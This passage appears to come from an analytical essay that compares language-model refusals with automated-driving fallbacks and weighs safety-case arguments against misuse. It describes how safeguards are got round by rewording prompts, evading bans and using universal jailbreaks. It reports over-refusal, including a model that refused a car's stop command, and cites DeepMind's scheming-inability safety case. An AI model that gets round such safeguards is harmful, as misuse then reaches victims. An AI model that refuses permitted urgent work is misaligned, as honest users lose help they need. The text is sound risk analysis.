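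Rewording also made the fallback less reliable. Across the five wordings of each dual-use prompt, models gave only safe answers in 53 per cent of cases, only unsafe ones in 21 per cent, and a mixture in 25 per cent. In the mixed cases, a user who received a safe answer could get an unsafe one by rewording the prompt. Regulation 157 restricts second attempts more tightly, because the driver cannot switch the system back on after a minimum risk manoeuvre until the engine has been restarted.

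Some models failed in a way that better detection alone would not fix. The researchers showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its answers, and asked what kind of response would be right. Some, including GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they had given unsafe detail the first time. A car would fail similarly if its software could recognise black ice in a photograph but did not slow down for it on the road. Newer models may do better.

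### The harm done by refusing

A refusal can also hurt people, as Hugging Face's security team found when commercial models would not help it analyse the July break-in. Bianco explains that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, which gives the attacker more time during a live intrusion. Bianco accepts that the same safeguards make sense in an ordinary business setting, and advises security teams to track how often their models refuse.

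Bianco works for a security company, but the refusals that Campbell and colleagues found in their study of a cyber defence competition support the same conclusion. A refusal there may have lost a student team some points, whereas a refusal during an attack on a hospital could delay the recovery of patient records.

People in a personal crisis may have even less time. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets might ask how many are dangerous, and a poisoner would ask the same question. A reply that starts with the number of a poison control centre could save the minutes that a flat refusal would waste. Someone who mentions suicide and gets only a refusal may not ask anyone else. These cases are hard to count because a user who gives up leaves no incident report, whereas a crime committed with a chatbot's help may end up in court.

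The previous section's cost rule can include this harm. Suppose a classifier flags a request about a flaw in server software, so the user has an 8.7 per cent chance of being malicious, as in the earlier example. A full answer to a malicious user does 500 units of harm. Refusing an honest user normally does 1 unit of harm, but does 100 if the user is dealing with an ongoing intrusion. A limited answer prevents 90 per cent of the misuse and spares honest users 70 per cent of the harm of a refusal. All these figures are invented.

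| Response | Expected harm on an ordinary day | Expected harm if honest users are under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Limited answer | 4.6 | 31.7 |
| Refusal | 0.9 | 91.3 |

Refusal is the best response on an ordinary day but the worst when the user is dealing with an intrusion. The developer usually can't tell whether an honest user is in that situation, so urgency is another hidden condition. An attacker can also easily claim to be dealing with an emergency.

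### Is a refusal a minimal risk condition?

The two kinds of fallback differ in several ways.

| | Car under Regulation 157 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measured condition, a failure or an unavailable driver | Wording, content or account history that suggests misuse |
| Delay | Normally at least 10 seconds, then braking | None for a refusal, longer for human review |
| Low-risk state | A standstill, preferably off the carriageway | No answer, if the user can do without one |
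| Whether it can be undone | The driver can restart the engine and drive on | The model can still answer later, but it cannot take back an answer |
| Cost of a false alarm | A delay, and some danger from other traffic | Anything from annoyance to a failed emergency response |

A chatbot has an advantage over a vehicle because it can safely pause before it answers. This advantage shrinks when the model is an agent in the middle of a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

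Handing over works better for a car than for a language model, because the car first offers control to a driver, who almost always wants to avoid a crash. A refusal also hands the task back to a person, but the developer doubts that person's purpose. An honest user may be left without the help they need, and a malicious one can try another wording or another model.

Someone who thinks refusal is close enough to a minimal risk condition could reply that a stopped car still carries risk. The Fords in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes each hit a stationary vehicle, and another car could likewise hit an automated car that has stopped in its lane. The standards reflect this risk. BSI's January 2020 definition described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but the June 2020 version requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. The draft UN rules also refer to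 a "mitigated" risk condition. In April 2026, SAE noted that the draft rules did not require manufacturers to report a car that had stopped in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The reply is right that a fallback does not have to be harmless, so refusal is not a bad fallback merely because it harms some people. But a fallback does have to be better than carrying on, and the system has to be able to tell when it is. For a car, whether the fallback is better depends mostly on things that sensors and maps can show, such as whether there is a hard shoulder and how fast the traffic is moving. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore recommends a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a car with a partial fault can choose among several.

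A language model could also have a hierarchy of responses, from a recast answer to a refusal. For some requests, the order of preference among these responses is clear whoever is asking. The cost rule already favours refusing any request for help making a pathogen spread more easily. For the parent's question about tablets, a poison centre's number and advice on what to do first would meet the urgent need and give a poisoner almost no help.

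With the server flaw, the ranking of possible responses by harm depends on the user. A refusal does the least harm if the user is an intruder, but the most if the user is a defender whose network is under attack. The model has to choose a response even though the user's role is unknown.

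## Safety arguments that do not need each user's purpose

If a safety argument holds whatever any particular user wants, the developer doesn't need to guess who is asking. There are at least four ways to make such an argument.

| Approach | Claim | Evidence needed | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | No user gets more than a set amount of dangerous help | Tests of how much the answers help people | Harmless answers that add up |
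| Inability | The model cannot give dangerous help | Tests of the model's abilities | Abilities that grow |
| Narrow deployment | The system does one job, and its hazards in that job are under control | A hazard analysis for the job, and tests that the system keeps to it | A narrow tool put to another use |
| Population rate | Misuse by all users together does less harm than a set threshold | Estimates of attackers, safeguards and damage | A rare attacker with catastrophic aims |

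### Limiting what anyone can get

Safe completions are partly an output limit, but users who announce a harmful aim still get different treatment. A full output limit would give everyone the same answer, so honest users would also lose the restricted content. For example, if no answer may contain working attack code, penetration testers have to write their own.

The developer also has to measure "help". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's capacity to cause harm, instead of asking whether the model ever produces dangerous text. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, in which novices attempted biosecurity knowledge tasks with either several language models or web search alone. Such trials capture the back-and-forth of real use, which automated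 tests largely miss, but answering questions about biology is only a proxy for the ability to build a weapon.

The limit has to cover everything a user receives. Suppose an attack has ten necessary steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, so the chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If a harmless-looking answer for each step raises that step's chance to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Ten answers that each add only ten percentage points to one step therefore make the attack about six times as likely to succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities for the stages of a cyberattack in the same way, with each probability conditional on success in the earlier stages. A developer can add up the answers that one account receives, but not those that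 the same person gets through other accounts or from other companies' models.

### Showing that the model lacks the ability

If a model cannot help with an attack, its users' purposes do not matter. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives a strong version of the claim of inability, that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used".

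*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument of this type that Google DeepMind made about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind first argues that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it were both very good at stealth and sufficiently aware of its own situation. DeepMind then uses tests on proxy tasks to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. An argument about human misuse could have the same structure.

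*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reuses this argument in a larger safety case and lists unresolved objections. One is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed model abilities that the tested model lacked. The larger case relies mainly on controls, and according to the paper, there is good reason to drop the inability part.

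Abilities also grow from one model to the next. SC Media reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 27 per cent of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and that a successor reached 76 per cent in November. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "High" risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the company's models at the next level, Critical, in August 2026. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that its strongest models are safe because they lack hacking ability, although this argument may still work for a small model with few tools.

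Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object more generally that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI treats a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at deployment. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. An AI developer could similarly try to keep a dangerous ability from forming, for example by removing some of the training data. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, caution that this may not work, because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses too.

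### Narrowing the deployment

The third approach, Khlaaf's, assesses each application separately. But a product with one job may still contain a model with many abilities, so Habli and colleagues distinguish the safety argument for a model trained for one purpose from the argument for a general-purpose model put to one use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) shows why this distinction matters. In its tests of four general language models in an open-source system that turns spoken commands into instructions for a car, one model refused a command to stop. Feakins and colleagues connect this to over-refusal, a problem that originates with the model's developer. A carmaker that buys such a model has no control over its training and often has to limit its behavior with plain-text instructions. The experiment shows that such failures occur, but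 it was not designed to measure how often.

Suppose a company builds an assistant that finds unpatched flaws in its own servers. If only written instructions keep the assistant to that job, an employee may talk it into examining another firm's servers. The company can prevent this by giving the assistant network access only to its own servers. But an intruder who gains access to the assistant can still ask for the list of flaws and use it to attack the company. The assistant has then done the job it was built for, but the safety argument fails because it depends on whoever reads the list wanting to fix the flaws.

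*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that engineers have often relied on a human operator to keep a system inside its domain, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. It concludes that safety has to include enforcing the domain. Terms of service that forbid uses outside a language model's domain leave enforcement to the user, who may have a harmful purpose.

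### Treating misuse as a rate

In the fourth approach, the developer accepts that some users are malicious and that a few will succeed, and claims only that the expected harm stays below a threshold. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, work through this argument for a hypothetical developer whose model could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot make an inability argument.

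The top claim is that, with safeguards, the model does not add more than a threshold amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths a year. Three claims support it:

1. The model could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one specified path, such as writing a computer virus.
2. Risk along that path stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures.
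3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

Most of the developer's work goes into supporting the second claim. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path, and a red team of paid testers tries to get the protected model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester takes to obtain each further answer, and grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Testers keep their accounts even when their behaviour would normally lead to a ban. A separate test measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time to the testers' results. This gives E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

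An "uplift model" then turns time into risk. If a novice makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards delay the same progress by E(r):

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage done by a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The developer calculates R with the protected model and with no model at all, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

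For example, suppose an attack requires 200 answers and a novice can use ten a day. The attack takes 20 days with an unprotected model, or 80 if getting past the safeguards adds 60 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 would persist for 80, the safeguards prevent nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how safeguards that every tester eventually defeats can still prevent most of the harm.

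Clymer and colleagues assume that the attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who need more than two weeks for an attempt. They make a fixed number of attempts a year, each independent of the others. They ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards, and the safeguards only slow them down. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false but think a developer can err on the safe side. For instance, the testers should be more skilled than the average novice, and they may start with whichever requests are easiest.

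The argument still depends on users' purposes through a and f(t), the number of attackers and their persistence, which the developer estimates by asking experts. A total for the whole population is easier to bound than one person's purpose, but the bounds can be wide. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion.

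### Half an event a year

A simpler sum shows how much depends on the base rate. Suppose a model receives 10 million relevant requests a year, of which one in 10,000 is malicious. The safeguards miss 5 per cent of the malicious requests, and 1 per cent of the misses lead to harm that would not otherwise have occurred:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5 events a year

The table varies the base rate tenfold in each direction. Its last column assumes that events are independent.

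| Base rate | Malicious requests | Missed | Events a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |

If the threshold is one event in ten years, only the last row meets it. A developer who does not know which row is right has to plan for the first, which would require safeguards that miss at most 0.1 per cent of malicious requests.

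The other terms can also change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) built tentative models of nine kinds of attack and found that AI raised the risk in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated. A more capable model could therefore increase several terms of the sum at once. Expected harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is 1 for a public interface and lower for restricted arrangements such as verified access. The factor can exceed 1 for downloadable models, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

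### When one success leads to many

The figure of 5 per cent is based on the assumption that misses are independent of each other. In practice, someone who finds a wording that works can post it online for many others to use. The worst case is what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a simple procedure that turns any question into one that the model answers as if it had no safeguards.

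Suppose that in 19 years out of 20 no such method spreads and the safeguards miss 1 per cent of malicious requests, while in the remaining year they miss 81 per cent. The average miss rate is still 5 per cent, so 1,000 malicious requests a year still lead to a long-run average of 0.5 events a year. But the expected number of events is 0.1 in an ordinary year and 8.1 in the bad year. A developer who tests the safeguards in an ordinary year will measure a miss rate of 1 per cent and underestimate the long-run risk by a factor of five.

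This is why the misuse safety case includes continued testing and a deadline. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to carry out an attack. A developer who repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would act in time. The argument is much weaker if an attacker can do great harm within days or with only a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem. A request for code that exploits a flaw in server software may fall into this category, since one good answer could be enough.

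### A rare attacker with catastrophic aims

Now suppose that one person a decade tries to use the model to kill a million people. With the same 5 per cent and 1 per cent as before, the expected number of successes is 0.00005 a year, or one in 20,000 years, and expected deaths are 50 a year. If the guess about how often such people appear is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, expected deaths could be anywhere from 5 to 500 a year. Experience cannot narrow this range, because ten years without an attack would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only attack rates above about 0.3 a year.

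Anterola and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the published evidence. They used their method to make an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. If the attacker is a trained biologist rather than a novice, the misuse safety case applies only through its first claim, which would have to show that the model adds little to what experts can already do.

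For requests such as those about pathogens, an argument based on an output limit is better because it doesn't require an estimate of how many attackers there are. For requests to the same model about door locks, a developer can use an argument based on a rate, which does need that estimate.

### Misuse in ISO 21448

The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault in the car's electronics, for instance when the software misjudges what is in front of the car. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO's examples are a driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 system and one who thinks a function is on when it is off. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) addresses such misuse by giving the driver clearer information about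 what the system is doing. That may well help a confused driver, but it doesn't address deliberate misuse, such as a burglar asking a chatbot about locks.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool a sensor on the steering wheel. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on a vehicle's security, but ISO 21448's overview of related standards has no entry for feature abuse. ISO began revising ISO 21448 in July 2026, and the revision's listed scope keeps the exclusion. Safety cases follow the same boundary. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, leaves out security because ISO 21448 excludes hostile attacks.

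A language-model developer who copied this scope would have a safety case that covered honest mistakes but not the burglar. Khlaaf helps explain this gap by distinguishing safety work, which prevents a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. A malicious user gets the system to help harm someone else, so the developer needs both kinds of work, which engineers have traditionally documented in separate cases.

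The practice of setting an acceptable level of risk does carry over from driving. The 2021 draft suggests that a manufacturer could derive this level from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres, and the misuse safety case sets a similar threshold. But nobody has a count of crimes committed with a chatbot's help that is comparable to the decades of crash records available to carmakers.

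### Which of the four is an operating domain

Only narrow deployment is an operating domain as the driving standards use the term, because it sets conditions that someone can check. For example, the developer can test a pharmacy chatbot on questions about the shop's products and opening hours, and the chatbot can decline anything else.

An output limit applies under all conditions, like a device that holds a car to 30 km/h on every road. Inability is a property of the system itself, like an engine too weak to exceed that speed. The rate argument depends on conditions such as working safeguards and a limited number of attackers, and a developer could withdraw the model if it learned that one had failed. But these conditions describe the whole service, so they cannot be used to tell whether a single request falls inside a domain. Similarly, a carmaker may use an accident rate to argue that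 its cars are safe on dry motorways, but the car must still detect whether the road is dry.
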